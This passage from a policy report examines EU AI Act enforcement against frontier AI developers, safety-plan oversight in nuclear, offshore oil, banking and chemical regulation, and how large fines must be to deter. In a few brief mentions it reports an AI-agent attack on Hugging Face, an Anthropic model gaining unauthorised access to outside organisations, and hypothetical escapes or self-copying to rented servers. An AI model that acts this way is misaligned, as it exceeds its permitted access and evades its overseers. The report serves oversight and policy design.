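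Companies that do not sign the Code must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Christoph reports that the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories, and that other companies should expect more requests for information, with more detail required. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. These are good reasons to sign, especially for a company that would have to write a safety plan for California anyway.

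Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have a longer grace period, until August 2, 2027, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. This probably matters little for frontier risk because developers replace their best models so quickly.

### From a request to a recall

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office's "first tool of choice" is technical discussions with developers, and it uses formal powers only when these are not enough.

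The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. It can ask for the documents a developer has to keep and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may demand the model's weights, its source code and the same access that the developer's own employees have. It may also make the developer stop logging what the officials do, which could otherwise help the developer prepare its next model for the tests.

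Outside experts can carry out the evaluation. The Commission must check their independence, including any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

If an evaluation raises a serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls these demands requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine.

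Article 93 lets the Commission require developers to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and representatives, but it omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To enforce those duties, the Commission would have to evaluate the model first, restrict it or impose a fine. The omission may be an oversight, but a developer could cite it to contest an order to comply with Article 55.

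The July regulation also lets the Commission act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. This power is narrower than the one the FRONTIER Act would give the US Commerce Secretary, who would not have to allege any violation.

The power to ban a model temporarily is also open to challenge. The regulation is based on two articles that let the Commission write detailed rules for evaluations and fining procedures, and a temporary ban does not clearly fall under either. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict models.

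The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, an online text that includes the July amendments. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Act sets the same maximum for every violation it lists, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that withhold information.

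The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the violation to reach a decision. Each formal step, even a request for information, restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

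For AI systems, the amended Act also allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies, but it does not expressly give the Commission this power for models. Daily penalties would be useful against a developer that kept refusing access to a model, because a single fine puts less pressure on the developer once the Commission has imposed it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

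Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other companies' models. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model.

The Hugging Face attack had just made the office's job more urgent. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A Commission official told the same outlet that the office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

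The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until the requests went out.

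A developer can be fined for failing to comply with these requests, even though their title, "Simple request for information", makes them sound optional. The Act's separate rules for AI systems do allow a company to decline a simple request, but the rules for models don't distinguish simple requests from others.

The AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Asking so many at once was a sensible start because the office could compare their answers and find gaps before bad practices became standard, and no company could complain of being singled out.

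The Commission's tone then hardened. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, adds that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Public accounts up to early December describe requests for information but no fine or recall.

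Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, excludes models that a company uses for research or development before placing them on the market. OpenAI can argue that this exclusion covers the unreleased research model behind some of the Hugging Face agents.

The Commission can reply that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, but the article applies only to models that meet the Act's definition. The Commission would have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model named in OpenAI's account, if it was on the EU market. A dangerous model that a company keeps for its own researchers may fall outside the Act, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of using such models.

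The AI Office is also small for the work it has taken on. Before August, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower figure for the unit that evaluates models.

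Even 40 people are little more than one per company that received a request in August, although not all of those companies develop frontier models. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 staff should supervise general-purpose models by 2030, which looks late given how fast models are improving.

### One institution with every power

If a developer tells the AI Office in a Model Report that its monitoring reliably stops models from escaping a test, then reports an escape a month later, the same office will have both documents. It can ask for the logs, test the model and open a case that can end in a fine. In California, the emergency office would have to pass the same case to the Attorney General.

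Central enforcement also avoids a problem the EU has had with data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce. Christoph notes that critics have accused some of them of having too few resources and applying the law inconsistently.

But the AI Office also has to judge the results of its own advice. It selected the chairs who drafted the Code, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and it discusses with companies how to follow the Code. Like an agency that approves plans, the Office may be reluctant to punish a developer that followed its advice, and might prefer to settle quietly. The Act makes settling easy, because the Commission can accept a developer's promise to reduce a risk, make the promise binding and close the case.

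A developer may object that the same institution acts as prosecutor and judge. The Commission has handled competition cases this way for decades, and the Court's power to change a fine is an important protection. In those cases, however, a company can also ask for an oral hearing, led by an officer independent of the investigators. The July regulation provides only for written replies. Adding a hearing officer would cost little and make the office's decisions easier to defend.

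Political pressure is the more serious risk. Commissioners are collectively responsible for the Commission's decisions, and they also negotiate trade agreements and promote European technology. In September 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, the Commission reportedly held back a fine on Google after its trade commissioner raised concerns. It announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Most leading frontier developers are American, so an AI case could easily attract the same pressure.

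The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating position would have made the AI Office an independent body with its own legal personality. The Commission instead set up the office inside its own administration in January 2024, and the final Act kept it there.

The Commission can cite EU case law to justify keeping these powers itself. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court ruled that an institution cannot delegate wide discretionary powers to an outside body, and deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable takes a lot of discretion. The argument has limits, because the EU's financial markets authority, a separate agency, already supervises and fines credit rating agencies.

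An independent agency would be better protected from trade disputes, but it would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists. Moving the work now would also disrupt the first investigations. The more urgent weakness is that nobody else can act if the Commission hesitates. National authorities can ask it to use its powers over models, but the Act sets no deadline for it to answer. For AI systems, the July amendments require the office to say within four months whether it will act, and the EU could extend that rule to models.

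### The British alternative

The UK government gave its AI Security Institute no statutory power to demand a model or penalise a developer, so the institute tests what companies agree to share. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, a research body inside the science and technology department, and renamed it in February 2025. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

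The institute's strength is its expertise. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, over twice as many as the AI Office's safety unit had in 2026. Developers may also be more open with the institute, as with CAISI, because neither can punish them. But a company can refuse to share a model, or release it despite the institute's warnings.

The AI Office could use that expertise. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. But the institute is not a regulator, so the EU might have to change the Act before the AI Office and the institute could compare confidential findings about the same model.

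## What happened when other industries filed safety plans with regulators

American companies that run nuclear plants, drill for oil at sea, store dangerous chemicals or operate very large banks must plan for disaster, and most send those plans to a federal agency. Some of these requirements are more than forty years old, so there is a record of whether filing a plan makes a company better prepared. That record overrepresents failures, because investigators usually study a plan closely only after it has failed, and nobody can count the accidents that good plans prevented.

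### Nuclear power: two reviewers and regular exercises

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Local officials had evacuation plans that covered the area within five miles of the plant. Within days they were trying to plan for everyone within 20 miles, more than 600,000 people. By then about 140,000 people had left, most on their own initiative.

President Carter responded by dividing the work between two agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, kept responsibility for emergency plans inside the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, explains that Carter moved federal responsibility for planning outside the plant to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and that a joint task force published guidelines for both in 1980. If a plant releases radiation, the NRC is concerned with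 how fast the operator detects the leak and raises the alarm, while FEMA is concerned with whether the county can sound its sirens, direct traffic and open shelters.

A nuclear plant operator must send the NRC its own emergency plans and those of the state and local governments, according to the NRC's *Federal, State, Tribal, and Local Responsibilities*. FEMA then decides whether the state and local plans are adequate and whether local officials could carry them out. A county might list enough buses to evacuate every school, for example, but have no agreement with the drivers.

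In a licensing hearing, the NRC presumes that FEMA's finding is correct unless somebody rebuts it. But FEMA cannot close a plant. If the NRC finds that preparedness around an operating reactor is inadequate, and nobody corrects the problem within four months, the NRC decides whether to shut the reactor down.

The two agencies also test the plans. Every two years the operator, the state and the counties act out an accident while federal evaluators watch. If the exercise goes badly, FEMA can call for a remedial one. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the operator pays for FEMA's work on exercises and for some of its plan reviews. The participants know the date in advance and can prepare, so a good result may overstate how well they would handle a surprise. Even so, an exercise can reveal problems that a desk review would probably miss, such as a dead telephone line or a confused chain of command.

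An emergency plan can depend heavily on people outside the company, as it did at the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that it could not evacuate residents safely and refused to take part in planning. The NRC granted a full licence in 1989, but by then the owner had agreed to close the plant, which had cost more than $5 billion and never went into commercial operation.

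No American reactor accident since 1979 has required a large evacuation, so the exercises are almost the only evidence that the plans would work. The regime also depends on mature engineering and on plants that don't move. Officials can draw a ten-mile zone around a reactor and find out who lives there, but they cannot do this for a stolen AI model.

### Offshore oil: the plan that BP filed

Before 2010 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the revenue. It also approved their plans, inspected their rigs and enforced the safety rules. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and the BP well beneath it released more than four million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico.

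BP's 582-page regional spill response plan listed walruses, sea otters and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, although none of them lives there, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*. The plan's wildlife experts included a professor who had died in 2005, four years before BP filed it. PEER, a group that supports whistleblowers in public agencies, found that the web address BP gave for an equipment supplier led to a Japanese shopping site. These mistakes suggest that nobody at MMS read the plan with much care before approving it, though they did not cause the explosion or make the spill worse.

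BP's claims about its equipment were a far more serious problem. According to *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (2010), BP stated that it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day. The well leaked for 87 days at an average of about 46,000 barrels a day, less than a fifth of what BP said it could handle, and overwhelmed the response. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes investigators who found that BP had no tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except drilling a relief well, which takes months. MMS had at most four or five employees in Houston overseeing BP's efforts.

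Waxman's committee also asked ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell for their plans. A single contractor had written all five plans, including BP's, and described them as "cookie cutter". Three of the other four also discussed protecting walruses, and all five relied on the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant in Mississippi. The Office of Senator Markey put the overlap between the plans at 90%. Companies can sensibly share equipment when they are unlikely to have major spills in the same month, but the shared text spread one contractor's mistakes across the industry, which an official who read only BP's plan could not have noticed.

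MMS had the power to reject these plans. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, MMS rarely showed them to other agencies with relevant expertise, such as the Coast Guard, and the public could neither comment on them nor read them after approval. The agency was short of staff and technical knowledge, and it faced constant pressure to issue permits quickly and bring in lease revenue.

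MMS also had poor information about accidents. It had proposed collecting more data on offshore incidents but abandoned the idea when the White House budget office agreed with the industry that it would cost too much. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses. Among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest reported injury rate. The National Commission took this as a sign that companies were failing to report many injuries.

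The spill plans had some value. Companies had to hold yearly drills, and a Coast Guard review found that the national response system had handled about 1,500 spills a year effectively. The system failed in a rare and extreme accident, which is the kind of event AI safety plans are meant to address.

By October 2011, Interior had replaced MMS with a leasing bureau, a safety bureau and a revenue office. The National Commission welcomed the plan to split MMS but thought it would not protect safety staff enough from pressure to increase production. It also wanted the Coast Guard and two environmental agencies to approve spill plans alongside Interior. In 2012 the new safety bureau had the industry practise lowering a well cap through nearly 7,000 feet of water, so a realistic test had been possible earlier.

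Interior ended the separation in July 2026 when it completed a merger of the leasing and safety bureaus, over objections from Democrats and environmentalists that it undid a key reform (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Senior lawmakers had asked for an investigation days earlier (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). In *Offshore Oil and Gas*, released on December 7, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, was still urging Interior to improve oil spill preparedness.

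The case is mainly evidence that a legal power to reject plans achieves little unless skilled people read them closely. The agency's conflict of interest may not explain the whole failure, since an independent agency with the same few experts might well have approved the same plan.

### Banking: rejection by two regulators

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required large banks to file resolution plans, often called living wills. In each plan, the bank explains how it could go through bankruptcy without a government rescue or a wider panic. Banks send their plans to the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. In 2016 the requirement applied to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, according to JD Supra. Congress later raised the general threshold to $250 billion.

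At first, neither the banks nor their regulators knew what a good plan looked like. The largest banks filed their first plans in 2012. In 2014 the regulators told 11 banks that their plans had serious shortcomings, but only the FDIC formally declared the plans not credible. The regulators first jointly rejected plans on April 13, 2016, almost four years after the first filings.

That day the regulators rejected the plans of JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon. The Federal Reserve (2016) announced that each bank had received a notice listing its deficiencies and had until October 1 to correct them. *Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans* (Grosshandler, Krimminger and colleagues, 2016) explains that the regulators also published guidance for the next round of plans.

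The FDIC and the Federal Reserve disagreed about two other banks. Only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible, and only the Federal Reserve found Morgan Stanley's not credible. Sanctions require a joint decision, so neither bank faced the threat of them, the Lincoln Daily News reported. In 2024 the FDIC found a deficiency in Citigroup's plan, but the Federal Reserve considered the same problem less serious, and the milder judgement prevailed. Requiring two agencies to agree makes it harder to act on a flaw, even though a second reviewer makes finding one more likely.

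If a bank does not correct its plan, the regulators can impose higher capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, which make the bank safer but less profitable. They can also limit its growth or activities. If the bank still has not produced an acceptable plan two years later, they can make it sell parts of its business.

Four of the five banks satisfied the regulators by December 2016. Wells Fargo did not, so the regulators barred it from setting up international banking entities or acquiring any non-bank subsidiary, and threatened to cap parts of its business if it failed again. The regulators accepted its revised plan in April 2017. These cases are good evidence that rejecting a plan can make a company rewrite it, although they do not prove that the new plans would work.

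FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations* describes concern that yearly deadlines left regulators too little time to review plans and banks too little time to use the feedback. In 2019 the regulators moved the largest banks to filing every two years.

Regulators can test parts of a living will, such as how quickly a bank can produce the necessary data, but they cannot rehearse a real bankruptcy. When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready. They arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead, partly because they feared that carrying out the plan would spread the panic. A government may hesitate to use an untested plan in the crisis it was written for.

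Banking is probably the closest of the four regimes to frontier AI, because it began with a few rich companies and no agreed standard. The main difference is that bank regulators had examiners inside these companies long before the first living will, so they could compare a plan with what they already knew about the business.

### Chemicals: overlapping plans and a lapsed law

Chemical plants answer to two main safety regulators. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects people and the environment outside the plant. OSHA requires a company to write safety procedures for dangerous processes and keep them at the plant, where an inspector may ask for them. The EPA requires about 12,000 facilities to file a risk management plan, including a worst-case scenario, at least every five years. The EPA does not approve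 a plan before a facility operates, but it can audit the plan and require changes.

The EPA and OSHA require much of the same accident-prevention work, so companies can largely use one set of documents for both. This overlap did not prevent a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, from exploding in April 2013 and killing 15 people, most of them emergency responders. The company had filed a plan with the EPA for its ammonia, but the EPA's list of regulated substances did not include ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded. OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985.

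The depot should also have reported its ammonium nitrate to the Department of Homeland Security, which ran a separate programme to keep dangerous chemicals from terrorists, but had not. Other companies had probably failed to report too. Anderson (2019), a GAO official, testified that more than 1,300 facilities had reported ammonium nitrate to the department by 2014, but that state records showed more facilities holding it. Some of those that had not reported were not required to, while others may have broken the law.

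The anti-terrorism programme, which began in 2007, had the strictest written rules of the three. GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) describes how it worked. Of the 45,000 facilities that reported their chemicals, the department classed about 3,200 as high-risk. Each of these wrote a security plan to meet 18 performance standards, such as controlling the perimeter and running background checks on staff. Officials approved the plan, were supposed to inspect the site every two years, and could order corrections.

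The approval requirement soon created a backlog. In 2013 GAO estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review about 3,100 plans, though it later sped up and finished sooner. The information in the files was also unreliable. ISHN, a trade magazine, reported that GAO found officials had not been verifying what companies told them about toxic releases. More than 2,700 of about 6,400 facilities had misreported the distance at which a toxic cloud could cause serious harm, and at least 1,200 of those had understated it.

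Emergency responders often could not see the files. GAO interviewed 15 local planning committees, whose areas included 373 high-risk facilities, and 13 had no access to the programme's secure data, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Responders Need More Data on CFATS Facilities' Inventories* (2018). Wider disclosure is also risky. Bean and Kolodny, two former officials of the agency that ran the programme, wrote in comments on a later EPA rule that its demand for public disclosure had alarmed security officials and chemical companies. They were arguing against the rule, but the concern is reasonable. Firefighters need to know what is in a burning building, but publishing that list online would also inform attackers.

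Agencies also had trouble keeping track of one another's work. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021) found that at least 550 of the 3,300 facilities in the anti-terrorism programme also fell under other federal programmes. When the agencies compared their lists, the number rose to more than 2,000. The law excluded more than 1,600 water and wastewater facilities, which left security gaps. A GAO official told Federal News Network that one facility had to rewrite a security plan, with the same content, because the anti-terrorism programme would not accept the version prepared for another agency.

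The programme ended on July 28, 2023, because Congress had authorised it only for a limited time. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a senator blocked the bill shortly before the summer recess. Officials immediately lost the power to inspect sites or require companies to follow their plans, and the screening of about 500,000 people for terrorist links stopped.

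The agency then lost expertise as staff cuts in 2025 reduced the number of employees working on chemical security from 214 to 52. By 2026 it no longer kept the programme's old data in a form auditors could readily use. It also had not assessed how the lapse affected security, so nobody can say how much protection the plans had provided.

### Who read, rejected, tested and punished

| Regime | Who reads the plan | Can a regulator reject it? | Exercises | Who punishes |
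|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | NRC on site; FEMA off site | Yes; the NRC decides, relying on FEMA off site | Full exercise every two years | NRC |
| Offshore oil before 2010 | MMS, rarely anyone else | Yes | Yearly drills, mostly useful for ordinary spills | MMS; courts after a spill |
| Banking | Federal Reserve and FDIC | Yes, if both agree | Tests of some parts only | Both regulators, jointly |
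| Chemical safety | EPA auditors; OSHA inspectors on site | No prior approval; the EPA can require changes | Drills at some facilities | EPA and OSHA separately |
| Chemical security until 2023 | Department of Homeland Security | Yes | Company drills; official inspections | Department of Homeland Security |

Both the good and the bad regimes had the power to reject plans. MMS approved a Gulf of Mexico spill plan that listed walruses among the local wildlife, while the bank regulators used their power to get four plans corrected within eight months. The bank regulators had experienced examiners, wrote down what was wrong and set a deadline. This supports the earlier argument for being cautious about requiring approval of AI safety plans before an office has the staff to judge them.

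Emergency exercises seem more valuable than longer plans, but the evidence is indirect. Nuclear operators practise constantly and have not needed a mass evacuation since 1979, but that is mainly because their reactors have not had another accident like the one that year. Oil companies also practised, but for a different accident from the one they had. An exercise helps only if somebody chooses a scenario the company would rather not practise.

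### What carries over to frontier AI

Waxman's committee obtained five oil companies' plans, each at least 500 pages long, and exposed their shared weaknesses in about a week. There are so few frontier developers that a few AI specialists could do the same with every large developer's safety plan. The specialists should read the plans side by side, since developers that must cover the same ten topics will be tempted to borrow one another's wording or hire the same consultants.

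Bank regulators asked for plans before they knew exactly what to require, then used the weaknesses they found to write guidance for the next round. Unsettled technical standards are a reason for an AI office to do the same. It could tell developers that a test for biological weapons risk was too easy, and publish its reasoning without the dangerous details. But it would need to move much faster than the bank regulators, who took four years to jointly reject a plan for the first time, because developers release new models every few months.

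Any standard written this way would need frequent revision. The chemical anti-terrorism programme went ten years without updating its cybersecurity guidance, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Needs To Review Cyber Security Guidance For Chemical Facilities, GAO Says*. Ten-year-old AI guidance would predate most of what current models can do.

Exercises suit AI particularly well because they do not require agreement about how dangerous a model is. An official could call a developer at two in the morning and say that, for the exercise, an agent has copied itself to a rented server. Evaluators could time how long the company takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the model, cut off its credentials and notify the state. They could also check whether a warning from a junior employee reaches the leadership. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's leaders did not understand the significance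 of messages that one of its teams had already seen. California, New York and Illinois do not require such exercises.

The people who would respond to an AI incident should take part as well. California's limits on who may read internal-use reports are sensible for details of a model's weaknesses, but the chemical programme shows that secrecy can easily exclude responders. A state could give health officials and cybersecurity teams the developer's emergency contacts and shutdown procedure without sharing the full report.

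Self-reported figures need spot checks. Four in ten chemical facilities got a basic safety distance wrong, and confusion probably explains many of the errors. An AI developer could just as easily misstate a test score or the computing power it used in training. An office that cannot inspect the underlying records, like California's today, would have little chance of noticing.

Some lessons from these industries do not transfer to AI. Evacuation zones depend on a hazard that stays near one site, and a two-year exercise cycle suits a reactor that changes slowly. The bank regulators could also limit a company's growth after rejecting its plan, because they already supervised almost everything it did. The three states gave their receiving bodies no comparable power over AI developers, so a developer's main reason to take criticism of its plan seriously will be the penalty a court could impose.

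## How large a penalty must be

A civil penalty deters a company only if the company loses more, on average, by breaking the law than it gains. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) set out this reasoning, treating an offender as someone who weighs the profit from an offence against the size of the punishment and the chance of receiving it. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell developed the theory in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000).

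### The deterrence rule

If a company gains g from a breach and has probability p of paying a fine F, its expected fine is p × F. The fine deters the company only if p × F is greater than g, so F must be greater than g divided by p.

Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year and a one in five chance of paying a penalty for any given breach (p = 0.2). That would be the chance if the state were 50% likely to discover the breach, 50% likely to sue once it knew, and 80% likely to win (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2).

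Suppose the developer's safety plan requires another week of testing before it releases a new model. If the model would add 2% to revenue, or $1 billion a year, releasing it a week early brings in about $19 million. Skipping the tests also saves their cost, which brings the total gain to about $20 million. The fine must then exceed $100 million.

A maximum fine of $1 million would deter this developer only from breaches worth less than $200,000, about two minutes of its revenue. The EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover would allow a fine of $1.5 billion and deter breaches worth less than $300 million.

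The rule leaves out delay and managers' attitudes to risk. A fine that arrives five years after the breach deters less than an immediate one. If the company discounts future costs at 10% a year, the $100 million fine would have to be about $161 million to have the same effect. On the other hand, cautious managers may obey the law to avoid a small risk of a very large loss, even when breaking it would be profitable on average.

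Bad publicity also adds to the cost of breaking the rules, but it probably cannot make up for a weak fine. Defenders of small fines can argue that publicity deters companies more than the fine does, and they can cite Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), who found that American companies that misled investors lost over seven times as much through damage to their reputation as through legal penalties. But Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value roughly equal to their legal penalties, which suggests little reputational loss. Customers and investors punish a company that cheats them more than one that endangers strangers, and a skipped test for biological weapons risk looks more like the environmental case.

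Polinsky and Shavell also consider a fine based on harm instead of gain. If a breach causes harm h, a fine of h divided by p makes the company bear the full expected harm, so it will break the rule only when its gain exceeds that harm. This suits offences such as minor pollution, where the cost of preventing every breach may exceed the damage. But nobody can say how much harm one skipped test causes, so the company's gain is a more practical basis for penalties under a safety plan.

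A government can strengthen deterrence by raising either the fine or the chance that a violator pays it. Becker pointed out that raising the fine is cheaper, because detecting violations requires investigators. The Senate Rules Committee's September 2025 floor analysis of SB 53 reports that California's Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants, which two maximum penalties a year would cover.

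Better detection would still be worth funding. If the chance of paying the fine rose from 20% to 80%, a fine just above $25 million would deter the $20 million breach. AB 1's embedded evaluators would probably raise that chance a good deal, and Illinois's yearly audits may do so from 2028. But better detection would not make a $1 million cap sufficient, because even a company certain to pay would profit from any breach worth more than $1 million.

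Regulators can also learn of violations from employees. SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales manager who learns that the company skipped a test would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. Under a $1 million cap, the same share would be at most $300,000, a poor reward for someone risking a career at a frontier developer.

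### What American laws and bills charge

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. The penalty applies to failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the safety plan, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the safety plan.

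SB 53 sets fines only for large developers. If a smaller frontier developer fails to report an incident or breaks its other duties, the Attorney General might be able to sue it under California's unfair competition law, which allows $2,500 per violation.

SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. If a developer reports an incident 30 days late, the state could treat this as one violation or argue for 30. The number of violations can matter more than the cap on the penalty for each. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted each misleading brochure and similar communication as a separate violation, at $1,250 each. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson. A developer that repeated one false claim in many documents might likewise be penalized for each document, but a single broken promise would give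 the state far fewer violations to count.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The 2026 amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Neither version would deter the hypothetical developer. At p = 0.2, the original penalties would deter a first violation only if the developer gained less than $2 million from it, and a later one only if the gain was less than $6 million. Under the amendments, these thresholds are $200,000 and $600,000.

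The vetoed SB 1047 came closer to what the rule requires. It would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the first penalty could have reached $100 million. But these penalties applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that skipped a test would otherwise have paid nothing.

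The July version of the FRONTIER Act has three levels of civil penalty. According to the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer of any size could pay up to $1 million a day for breaking its ordinary duties on safety plans, audits, transparency and incident reports. The very largest developers could pay the same amount for failing to hire a licensed verifier, denying it access or misrepresenting how they will correct a weakness.

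A developer that operates without a current disclosure statement would pay $10,000 a day. Even the smallest company with this duty has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or more than $900,000 a day, so the fine would add about 1% to its AI spending. The government might argue for the $1 million rate, because the disclosure duty is in the same section as the ordinary duties. A court would probably apply the lower figure, since Congress would have written it for this specific breach.

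The highest penalty, $10 million a day, is for breaking an emergency order. If a developer ignored a provisional order for its full 45 days, it could owe $450 million.

| Law or bill | Conduct covered | Maximum civil penalty | How violations count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | 10% of the model's training compute cost; 30% for later violations | Per violation |
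| SB 53 | Documents, false statements, incident reports and broken plans; large developers only | $1 million | Per violation; no rule for continuing breaches |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Safety and transparency duties | $10 million; $30 million for later violations | First and later violations |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Serious violations by large developers | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | First and later violations |
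| FRONTIER Act: ordinary duties and verification | Plans, audits, transparency, incident reports, access for verifiers | $1 million | Each day |
| FRONTIER Act: disclosure statement | Missing or false statement, or late fee | $10,000 | Each day |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | Breaking an order | $10 million | Each day |

Bigger fines would not close one gap in the FRONTIER Act. If a verifier tells a developer to strengthen its protection against the theft of model weights, and the developer honestly replies that it will do nothing, the section on verifiers sets no fine. The government could penalise the refusal only if it also broke the developer's own plan or the minimum requirements for plans. The bill also sets no fine for a verifier that lies in a report, although the verifier could lose its licence.

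Mowshowitz describes AB 1 as SB 53 with "actual enforcement", among other additions. The summary from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan gives no penalty amounts and focuses on the evaluators and emergency orders. These measures could matter more than a higher cap on fines. If a model brought the hypothetical developer $5 billion a year, a 45-day suspension would cost about $616 million in revenue, hundreds of times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

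### Ways to set a fine

A fixed cap is simple and predictable, but it doesn't vary with a company's size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that has just passed SB 53's threshold of $500 million. For the hypothetical developer it is 0.002%, equivalent to $2 for a household earning $100,000. Inflation also erodes the cap unless the law provides for yearly increases, and SB 53 does not.

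A maximum fine set as a percentage of turnover grows with the company, but a maximum of 3% would be zero for a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing. The usual remedy is to set the maximum at the percentage or a fixed sum, whichever is higher. A percentage can also produce odd results for a conglomerate that earns most of its revenue from advertising or shopping, because it would face a much higher maximum than a specialist AI company for the same breach.

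A high maximum fine does not guarantee high fines. European data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's annual revenue, but the record fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was only about 1% of the company's revenue in the previous year.

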